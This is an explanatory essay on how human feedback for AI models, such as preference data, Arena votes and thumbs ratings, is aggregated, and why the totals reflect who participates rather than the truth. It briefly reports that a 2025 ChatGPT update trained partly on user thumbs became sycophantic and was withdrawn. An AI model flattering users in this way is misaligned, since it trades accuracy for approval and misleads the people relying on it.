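# When Aggregated Human Feedback Reflects Who Participates Rather Than What Is True

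## How many human judgements become one score

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on people's judgements of the answers those models write. They train models on the judgements, use them to help decide whether a new version is ready for release, and cite public leaderboards built from other people's votes. Each of these uses combines thousands or millions of judgements into a score, a rank or a retrained model, so a single judgement has almost no effect. The combined result summarises the judgements of the participants, the people who gave them, though it is easily read as the opinion of the public or a measure of which answers are correct. How well it matches either depends largely on who the participants were and why they took part.

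Suppose someone opens Arena, a public voting site, and types "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" Two answers appear side by side, from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor prefers the left one and clicks to vote for it. The ranking uses only one row of data from this visit, which contains the two model names and the winner. A statistical fit combines that row with all the others to give each model one score, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of score. The vote can also be used in training. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers. A developer can train its next model on the row and the text of the two answers, as an example of what people prefer, which shifts that model very slightly towards answers like the one on the left.

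### Where the judgements come from

Much of the feedback used in training comes from paid workers, usually called annotators or labelers. A developer or contractor hires them, gives them written instructions and asks them to compare answers. The pools can be small. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the voting site, lists 143 people behind one widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The dataset holds 338,704 conversations, an average of nearly 2,400 per person.

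Voting sites rely on volunteers instead. By January 2024 Arena had collected about 243,000 votes from some 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. They get free use of the models and decide, without instructions, what to ask and whether to vote.

Users of deployed assistants give a different kind of feedback. They can rate a single answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji, without comparing it to another answer, though most people never do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart that users of the company's chatbot can add to a message by holding a finger on it. About one message in a thousand received a heart.

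Developers also use forum votes from people who were not judging AI. Readers of Reddit and Stack Exchange vote on one another's posts, and developers later treat the higher-scoring of two replies as the preferred one. Anthropic's researchers did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). For Stack Exchange, they took the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of upvotes, rounded it, and added 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer. An accepted answer with seven upvotes scores 4, and an unaccepted one with a single upvote scores 1.

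Raw vote counts favour early comments, which have longer to collect votes. Stanford Human Preferences, a set of 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit communities, therefore also considers timing. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it came later than its rival and still scored higher. The margin can be tiny. *WorldPM* (2025), which scores replies by upvotes minus downvotes, reports that close pairs (such as two upvotes against one) were about as useful for training as lopsided ones. One reader's vote can therefore decide which reply a model learns to favour, and a few readers cast most of the votes. In the Reddit data behind *Cura* (2023), the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, though the data covers only accounts that had chosen to make their votes public, which may not be typical.

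### The formula

To turn pairwise choices into scores, ranking sites and many training pipelines use the same piece of mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to everyone's score changes nothing. To fit the model, a computer searches for the set of scores under which the observed wins and losses would have been most probable.

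The formula lets votes on some pairs help predict the results of others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, which are odds of 1.5 to 1 in each case. The formula multiplies odds along the chain, so it predicts that A will beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. But it always places the competitors on a single scale. If voters in fact preferred C to A, no set of scores could reproduce all three results, and the fitted scores would be the compromise that most closely matched the votes.

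### From preferences to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons like these to change how a model behaves. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing, and on its own it tends to reproduce whatever patterns that writing contained, harmful ones included. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the steps by which human judgements then reshape it. Slightly condensed, they are:

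1. **Collect comparisons.** People see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If several people judged the same answers, the developer may take the majority's choice or keep the split. The resulting records are called preference data.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training adjusts it so that the answers people chose get higher numbers than the answers they rejected.
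3. **Train against the reward model.** The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

The second step applies the Bradley–Terry model, with individual answers as the competitors. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log P(chosen beats rejected), and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below.

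Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 prefer the first. If all 100 choices go into the data, the penalty is smallest when the first answer scores about 0.85 above the second, because the formula gives 70% at that gap. The reward model has then learned the split among those raters quite accurately. But the third step rewards high scores, so a model that trains hard enough against them will write the first kind of answer nearly every time, even though 30 of the 100 raters preferred the other. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the idea that one model can represent many people's preferences at all as one of the method's presumptions.

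Companies usually combine several reward signals. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it takes into account, and notes that the weights among the signals shape the behaviour that comes out. One update in April 2025 added a signal from ChatGPT users' thumbs. (OpenAI began withdrawing that update within days, because the model had become too eager to please.)

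Han and colleagues built a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. It does not use Bradley–Terry, because a heart is not a comparison. They trained it on a million examples, raising the share of messages with hearts from roughly 0.1% to 10%. Every other message counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it or never touches the button. They also used a reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, the latter fitted to paid annotators' pairwise choices with a Bradley–Terry penalty. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and hearts at 0.3. Including hearts changed the answers that everyone in one arm of a live test received, and the trained model drew 28% more hearts than a version with no weight on them.

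Some newer methods leave out the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, the best known, adjusts the language model directly so that chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. This makes training much simpler, but it still relies on the same preference data from the same people.

### From votes to a leaderboard

Arena ranks whole models by having visitors compare them in short conversations. A visitor writes any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep talking to both until ready to vote. The four options are that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the rankings if the visitor could already see the names. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because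 it is hard to get a large crowd to share one marking standard.

The fourth button, "both are bad", fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it judges each answer rather than comparing the two. The site added it on 29 April 2023, within days of the first votes, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Analysts have to choose how to handle these votes. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, drop them when fitting their own scores to Arena's data, and count a tie as half a win for each side.

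The site appears in sources under several names. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and later became a company called LMArena. It took its present name, Arena, in January 2026. In mid-2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month, across the whole platform, including images, video and code (*$100M in eight months*). The text leaderboard alone rested on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

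Leaderboards convert Bradley–Terry scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which, as Moondra and colleagues explain, a gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. The gap between two models is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. If a model wins 55% of its contests with another, its odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. The logarithm of 1.22 is 0.087, and 400 times that is 35 points. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead to 76%.

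On that day in November the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493. By this conversion, the 34-point gap means that the leader should win about 55 of every 100 decisive votes against number fifteen. It led the second model by 7 points, which is a win rate of 51%. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the best and worst ranks it could hold, given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. More votes reduce that uncertainty, and the standard calculation does not account for whether they come from new people or from people who have already voted.

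The fit does correct for how often Arena shows each pair of models. Arena shows some pairs more than others, mainly those of similar strength, because they take the most votes to separate. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, so a vote on a pair shown four times as often counts a quarter as much. They don't adjust for how often each person votes, and Arena invites visitors in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like.

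Arena could add a correction for voters. Bradley–Terry models can take extra terms, and Arena already uses some to adjust for the length and formatting of answers (an adjustment called style control). In a side project, RedTeam Arena, it ranked the human players jointly with the models. But a correction for voters needs data on voters. The public log for 2023 and 2024 included a scrambled identifier derived from each voter's network address, which Chen and colleagues used to follow individuals over time. The more recent release that Moondra and colleagues analysed does not identify voters. The basic example in LMArena's published leaderboard code loaded three columns from that release: the first model, the second model and the winner.

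The standard formula has a term for each model but none for who voted, so a model's score can change when the mix of voters does. Suppose, for illustration, that one group of visitors prefers model A to model B 60% of the time, and another group only 40% of the time. If the first group casts three quarters of the votes, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points, about the distance between first and fifteenth place in November. If the second group casts three quarters, A trails by 35 points, though nobody in either group has changed their mind.

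## Truth, public opinion and participants' opinion

In that example, model A leads or trails by 35 points depending on which group of visitors votes more. Each figure accurately measures what the site's voters preferred, but it can be badly off if a reader uses it to judge which model the wider public would prefer or which gives more accurate answers.

Surge AI, which sells data labelling and so has an interest in criticising free votes, describes a mistaken vote on Arena. Two models had answered a question about cake pans. One claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, the other correctly said that their volumes differ, and a visitor voted for the first answer. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much. But nobody can tell from one vote whether Arena's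 visitors are unusually careless about cake pans or whether most people would have chosen the same answer.

### Two gaps and some noise

Suppose 500 visitors vote on that pair of answers and 57% choose the correct one. Suppose also, though nobody would know this in practice, that the share would settle at 55% if the same kinds of visitors went on voting indefinitely, and that 70% of the public would choose correctly. If everyone chose correctly, the share would be 100%. The total is 43 points too low, and the shortfall has three parts:

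total − truth = (total − participants' opinion) + (participants' opinion − public opinion) + (public opinion − truth)

57 − 100 = (57 − 55) + (55 − 70) + (70 − 100)

The 2 points are sampling noise, the luck of which visitors voted. With 500 independent votes, noise of about 2 points in either direction is typical. It shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so 50,000 votes would reduce it to about 0.2 points.

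The other two parts stay at 15 and 30 points no matter how many votes come in. The 15-point gap exists because the participants differ from the target population, the people whose opinion the total is meant to represent. This population, called "the public" here, might be all the adults in a country or all the users of one product. Participants may differ from it because a site attracts unusual people or because people's opinions affect whether they vote. The second case has its own formula. The 30-point gap is shared error, which would remain even if the sample were perfectly representative.

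Making the votes more representative of the public can also make them less accurate. If the site's visitors were mostly keen bakers, 90% of them might choose the correct answer about cake pans. Reweighting their votes to match the public would then lower the figure to 70%, which reflects public opinion better but is weaker evidence of the correct answer. A developer therefore has to decide whether it wants to measure public opinion or find the correct answer before it makes any correction.

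Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Both gaps could contribute to that disagreement, as could differences of taste and any mistakes by Surge AI's reviewers. The 52% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a more representative crowd would have voted better.

### Which questions have a true answer

Public opinion can differ from the truth only on questions that have a true answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), some fact has to make a decision correct, and that fact must not depend on who votes or how the votes are counted. The volume of a cake pan meets this condition, and so do medical claims, such as the right dose of a drug for a child. Even an ideal crowd can get a medical question wrong when the available evidence is too thin to settle it, but the question still has a true answer.

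Most people would say there is no fact about which of two poems is better. But "Which poem do Arena's visitors prefer?" and "Which poem do British adults prefer?" are separate questions, each with its own correct answer. The two groups can prefer different poems without either result being wrong. Reporting the visitors' preference as the public's would be an error.

Whether an answer is harmful can be a question of fact or of a community's standards. If the answer gives instructions for mixing cleaning products, chemistry determines whether the mixture would poison someone. Whether a joke is offensive is different, and Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of a community's standards. On that view, public opinion is the truth, so there is by definition no gap between them, and the only lasting error is the difference between the participants' opinion and the public's. The right answer still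 depends on which public the developer has in mind. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) cite research by Jiang and colleagues in eight countries. People differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country they agreed that support for mass murder is very harmful.

Political neutrality is harder to classify. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne thinks the decision whether to take a stance needs democratic input. A representative group of raters could have the standing to make that decision. "Neutral" might also mean that supporters of each side find the answer fair. Whether they do is a fact about opinions, but a simple majority vote measures it poorly, because if 70% of the raters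 support one party, an answer that flatters that party can win. The developer would have to count each side's ratings separately.

A single vote often covers several of these questions at once. One reply about a child's medicine may give the right dose in a cold tone, while the other is warm but gives the wrong dose, and the visitor has to judge both accuracy and tone with one vote. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgement on each quality, from raters suited to judge it.

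### Asking for an opinion or asking for a rule

Researchers who collect labels face a similar choice when they write the instructions. Röttger and colleagues distinguish "descriptive" annotation, which asks raters for their own view, from "prescriptive" annotation, which asks them to apply a view someone else has written down. They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 raters, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

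| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines made a large difference to agreement, but the short definition made none. Raters who had only the definition also disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their own view, which suggests they relied on their own opinions. A developer that asks people to pick the "more helpful" answer with little other guidance will probably end up surveying its raters' opinions.

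High agreement doesn't show that the labels are true. The raters with guidelines agreed because they were applying the same rule, and they would presumably have agreed about as well on an equally clear but bad rule. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Röttger and colleagues point out that when raters give their own views, disagreement may reflect real differences of belief or mistakes.

A prescriptive scheme aims to capture the view of whoever wrote the rule, so a representative pool of raters has no special value. OpenAI took roughly this approach for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. In the 2022 paper that Coyne quotes, OpenAI's researchers said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They counted disagreement with their own labels as error and used agreement to help choose workers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Like OpenAI, Anthropic collected comparisons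 of answers that year, but its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so they treated disagreement as information.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a mathematical reason to trust a majority when a question has a true answer. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, the voters' errors are independent, and everyone votes sincerely, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Adding voters raises the majority's probability of being right towards 100%.

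For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and over 101 tosses the weighted side nearly always comes out ahead. The same arithmetic works against voters who are worse than chance. If each of the 101 is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and more voters would make it worse.

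AI feedback meets these conditions unevenly. One condition is that exactly one of the two answers is correct. But two models can both be right about a cake pan, or both be wrong, and we learn little about accuracy from a vote between two wrong answers.

People choosing between two answers may do worse than the 50% expected from chance, because a confident tone can sway them. When the wrong answer is more persuasive, most people may choose it. How often they do has to be measured, and it differs from one kind of question to another.

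Independence is the condition that feedback most clearly violates. Secret voting doesn't guarantee it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes when the same evidence misleads them. A tidy layout or a plausible false detail can push everyone who compares the same two answers toward the same choice. Most visitors to Arena write their own prompts, but a model that sounds confident does so with all of them. One person's votes are not independent of each other either. In a small paid pool like the one behind Anthropic's dataset, each person's later choices mostly reflect the same leanings as their first ones.

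A shared cause of error limits how accurate a majority vote can be, however many people vote. Suppose that a fifth of all questions are trick questions, and that each voter is right 60% of the time on ordinary questions but only 40% of the time on trick ones. A single voter is right 56% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters gets about 98% of the ordinary questions and 2% of the trick ones right, or 79% overall. A majority of a million would get 80%, because it would be right on every ordinary question and wrong on every trick one. If each voter instead had a 56% chance of being right on every question, with independent errors, a majority of 101 would already reach 89%, and a majority of a few thousand would almost always be right.

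Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a similar result for groups that estimate a quantity and take the middle estimate. They assume only that people tend to be competent, meaning that a situation in which people do well is at least as likely as one in which they do equally badly. Larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability approaches certainty only if no situation misleads people. Their theorem is more believable than Condorcet's, and it gives a developer less reason to expect that ten million votes will correct an error made by ten thousand.

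Sincerity is probably the easiest condition for ordinary users to meet. In a small jury, a voter who wants the group to be right can have a reason to vote against their own belief, because their vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and an even split is evidence that the case is doubtful. In a crowd of thousands, a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result that the wish to say what one thinks easily outweighs this reason. Companies and organised groups may have other motives. Even a sincere vote may express which answer a visitor enjoyed more rather than which one they think is true.

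### The same people in different proportions

Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, but real voters differ. Suppose that on some question informed voters are right 90% of the time and everyone else 40%, because the wrong answer sounds better. If 30 of 101 voters are informed, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If only 10 are informed, the figure drops to about 14%, even though only the mix of voters has changed and not what any individual knows or believes.

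| Informed share | Average chance of a right vote | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 50% | about half the time | about half the time |
| 10% | 45% | 14% | under 0.1% |

When 20% of voters are informed, the average chance of a right vote is exactly one half (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). Crossing this threshold affects the larger crowd more. With 1,001 voters, the majority is almost always right above 20% and almost always wrong below it, because the extra votes average out the noise and the result then depends on who votes.

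If 30% of the public is informed and 10% of voters are, a large vote of the public would produce the right answer, but the actual vote will produce the wrong one. A gap of only 10 percentage points between participants' opinion and public opinion is enough to reverse the outcome here. If only 10% of the public is informed, even a representative sample will produce the wrong answer with high confidence. Doing better would require a different method, such as giving more weight to voters with a record of being right.

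### The case for large crowds

Crowds of amateurs have nevertheless done remarkably well, most famously at guessing the weight of an ox. At a livestock show in Plymouth, people paid sixpence each to estimate what the animal would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, 787 of which were usable. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported a middle estimate of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the original papers and corrected these figures slightly, to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb. The average guess was also 1,197 lb.

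James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), the book that popularised the phrase, with this contest. His explanation, according to *The Logic of Diversity*, is that averaging many independent, unbiased guesses usually gives a result closer to the truth than any one of them. The social scientist Scott Page gives the general formula for the expected squared error of an average of n guesses:

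bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

Bias is how far people's guesses lean in one direction on average, variance is how widely each person's guess tends to stray, and covariance is how far people's errors move together. Only the variance term vanishes as the crowd grows. The guesses at Plymouth had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. With no bias and no covariance, the average of 787 such guesses would typically be off by about 2 lb. If the errors had a correlation of just 0.1, the typical error would be about 20 lb, and adding more competitors would never bring it below 19 lb.

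In what Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of the crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity (variance) of their guesses. The theorem is an identity, true of every crowd, including badly mistaken ones, so it does not show that diversity makes crowds accurate, though it is sometimes read that way. For example, guesses of 1,190 and 1,204 lb average 1,197 lb, which is exactly right. Adding a third guess of 1,497 lb raises the diversity from 49 to about 20,000, but it raises the average squared error by even more, and the crowd's average is now 100 lb too high. Romaniega (2023) criticises arguments that give diversity and ability equal standing in this theorem, and sets out assumptions under which ability matters more. Page's own case for diversity depends on conditions, and a comment on his work at Econlib (2008) notes that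 individual competence is one of the key ones.

The crowd at Plymouth may have been unusually competent. A reader, Perry-Coste, wrote to *Nature* that at such contests in Cornwall the great majority of competitors seemed to be butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, many of whom entered often and learned from past results. He thought the result was the voice of experts rather than of the people. Galton replied that some 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that the extreme guesses were too wild, but admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future entry cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

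Even if Galton was right about the entrants, a crowd can do well without many experts. Suppose only 10% of voters know the answer and the other 90% choose at random between two options. The average chance of a right vote is 55%, but a majority of 1,001 voters will be right more than 999 times in 1,000, because the random votes nearly cancel and the informed ones decide the result. AI feedback could work this way on many questions. One visitor may know chemistry and another Polish grammar, and each can decide the vote on their own subject if everyone else splits evenly. Accidental clicks also make little difference. If 60% of voters prefer one answer and a tenth of all voters press the wrong button, that answer still gets 58% of the vote. In a 2022 passage that Coyne quotes, Anthropic's researchers expressed a similar hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less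 checking.

The argument fails if the uninformed voters lean the wrong way. If the 90% are right 40% of the time rather than 50%, the average falls to 46%, and the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong. So a large crowd can be trusted on a question of fact when its members are, on average, more than 50% likely to be right about that question, and when nothing the formula leaves out makes them err together. For a numerical estimate, the equivalent condition is that high and low errors balance. Unlike the animal at Plymouth, a chatbot's answer may come from a model that developers have trained to produce text people like, which gives uninformed voters a reason to lean the same way.

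## When the decision to give feedback depends on the opinion

Most people who use a chatbot never press the thumbs buttons under its answers. Users decide for themselves whether to press them, and someone who is delighted or furious has more reason to do so than someone who got a decent recipe. The low number of ratings would hardly matter if the raters were a random sample, because the answers of 1,000 randomly chosen users are enough to estimate what share of all users are satisfied to within about 3 percentage points, whether the product has a million users or a billion.

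Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to give feedback and that decision is related to what they would say. It is easy to confuse with having a small sample because a low response rate can cause both. The error in a small random sample is due to chance, so a second sample would be off by a different amount, perhaps in the other direction. Self-selection skews the total in the same direction every time, so collecting more clicks doesn't correct it.

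### The size of the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between the average among people who responded and the average in the whole population:

recorded average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who responded, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the population, which is zero if everyone agrees. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between opinion and responding. It is positive if satisfied people respond more often and negative if they respond less often. Random selection keeps it very close to zero.

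The derivation takes only a few steps. Give every user two numbers: X, which is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not, and R, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The average of X among the clickers equals the average of R × X over all users, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true average of X gives

(average of R × X − average of R × average of X) / f

The numerator is the covariance of R and X, which equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The argument doesn't depend on why people click, so the formula holds for any set of responses, as long as people record what they really think.

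Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, each of whom has seen one answer, and exactly half are satisfied. Satisfied users click a thumb 1.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.5% of the time. That produces 75,000 thumbs-up and 25,000 thumbs-down, so the dashboard shows 75% approval when the truth is 50%. In the formula, f is 1%, σ is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.05:

0.05 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

A correlation of 0.05 is half the maximum possible when so few people respond. It would be only 0.10 even if every click came from a satisfied user. The second term is nearly 10 here, so this small correlation produces a large error.

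The effective sample size of the 100,000 clicks is the number of randomly chosen users who would give an equally accurate estimate. A random sample of n people has a typical squared error of σ²/n, so we set 0.25/n equal to 0.25² and get n = 4. The clicks are about as informative as asking four random users. The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be about 0.3 points, roughly a ninetieth of the actual error. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." One contributor to a statistics blog's discussion, *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), explains that the problem comes from error bars that count only sampling error.

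Having more users doesn't make the data more accurate. With a billion users and the same click rates, there would be 10 million clicks, but they would still show 75% and still be only about as accurate as four random answers. A random sample does get more accurate as it grows, so the gap between the two widens. At 10 million users, the error from self-selection is about 160 times the typical error of a random sample with the same number of responses as there were clicks, and at a billion users it is about 1,600 times.

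Encouraging more people to click might help, depending on who responds. If a pop-up multiplies both click rates by ten, to 15% and 5%, recorded approval stays at 75%. If it instead brings the rates to 10.5% and 9.5%, the same share of users click overall, but recorded approval drops to 52.5% and the clicks are worth about 400 random answers. More responses give real protection only when they come from much of the population. Meng calculates that with an average correlation of 0.05, responses from half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than 400 random ones.

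Real correlations can be much smaller than 0.05 and still matter. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Meng then imagined pooling polls that covered 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, response rates would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, such as 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else. Yet the pooled polls would be only about as accurate as 400 randomly sampled answers, with a margin of error near 5 points instead of the 0.06 that their size suggests.

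### Why the clicks alone cannot reveal the bias

A developer that knew ρ could subtract the error. But, as Meng points out, ρ can't be estimated from the responses alone, because everyone in the data responded. Estimating it requires knowing something about the opinions of people who didn't respond.

With a simple yes-or-no opinion, the recorded odds equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' click rates. Many combinations give the same result. All four of these products would show 75% approval:

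| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users' click rate, relative to dissatisfied users' |
|---|---|
| 25% | 9 times as high |
| 50% | 3 times as high |
| 75% | the same |
| 90% | one third as high |

The last row shows that self-selection can also make a product look worse than it is. If people mostly use the feedback buttons when something breaks, the ratings on the dashboard will be too low.

When a developer compares two versions of a model, the bias sometimes cancels out enough to show which version satisfies more users. If satisfied users are three times as likely to click as dissatisfied users under both versions, a rise in satisfaction from 50% to 60% raises recorded approval from 75% to 82%. But a new version can also change who clicks. Suppose it satisfies only 45% of users, but delights them so much that they click 2.5% of the time, while dissatisfied users still click 0.5% of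 the time. Recorded approval rises from 75% to 80% although fewer people are satisfied, and nothing in the thumbs data would distinguish this from a real improvement.

The solution is to collect opinions from people who didn't volunteer them, for example by asking a random sample of users a question and working hard to get replies from most of them. Even a few hundred such answers would be far more useful than the 100,000 clicks, and comparing the two would show how far off the clicks were. In a rare case from public health, an independent count made such a comparison possible on a very large scale.

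### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

In the first half of 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting doses, so the true share was approximately known. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's figures.

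| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook users' news feeds | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | An online panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

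The Facebook survey put the vaccinated share at 70% at the end of May, when the CDC's count was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). By the same arithmetic as for the thumbs button, that 17-point error made the survey about as accurate as nine random answers. Bradley and colleagues estimated that its effective sample size was below 10 in April. Its published margins of error were too narrow to see on a chart. The smallest survey had the widest margins, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of the survey's 11 waves.

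The Facebook survey's error came partly from underrepresenting some groups. People with no education beyond high school are 39% of American adults but were only 21% of the survey's respondents, even after weighting, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The survey also had too few Black and Asian respondents. But these gaps can't explain all of the error, because the Census survey adjusted for education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also mattered. Both were related to vaccination, and neither of the two large surveys adjusted for them.

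The errors also grew over time, from a few percentage points in January, so the surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising as well as how many people had been vaccinated. Biased feedback may therefore not give reliable trends either. Such errors can grow even if people don't change how they respond. If the kind of person who answers surveys is also the kind who gets vaccinated early, the relationship between answering and being vaccinated appears only once vaccines are available.

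This is not a pure measurement of self-selection, for two reasons. The calculation puts every source of error into the correlation, including people the survey could never have reached and people who misreported. The small survey also did well because it recruited carefully (the company lent tablets to panel members who had no internet at home), and not all small surveys do. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure.

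*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India between May and September 2021. A survey with about 25,000 responses a week, from the international version of the Facebook project, had an average error of 37%. A designed survey with about 2,700 had an average error of 14%, which is still large.

Feedback buttons are in some ways a harder case than these surveys. Facebook invited a random selection of its active users to answer a question about a fact. People who press a thumbs button choose to do so without an invitation, and the opinion they record is a likely reason for that choice.

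### Early fans and extreme ratings

Online reviews are closer to thumbs buttons, since customers decide whether to write one. Researchers have also used them to study two stages of self-selection: who buys the product, and which buyers post a rating.

Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, studied the first stage using about 135,000 Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardback books. The first people to buy a new book are often fans of its author, so they will probably like it more than later readers. If so, ratings should start high and fall. Ratings fell for 71% of the books, rose for 18%, and showed no clear trend for the rest. Across the whole sample, the fitted average started at about 4.3 stars out of 5 and settled towards 3.9, and roughly half of that drop came in the first month.

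Fake praise from publishers and the author's friends could produce the same curve. Li and Hitt therefore dropped each book's first five reviews, and the results barely changed. They also found that ratings were more likely to decline for authors who had already published more books, which fits the explanation about fans because established authors have more fans.

In about a quarter of the books with falling ratings, the average dipped below its long-run level before recovering. On average, the dip lasted from the sixth to the nineteenth week after release and was about 0.16 stars deep. Li and Hitt think it happened because later buyers took the fans' ratings at face value, and some bought a book that didn't suit them and wrote disappointed reviews. If they are right, the bias in early feedback affected who reviewed next, and the average of all the reviews so far was too high at first and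 then too low.

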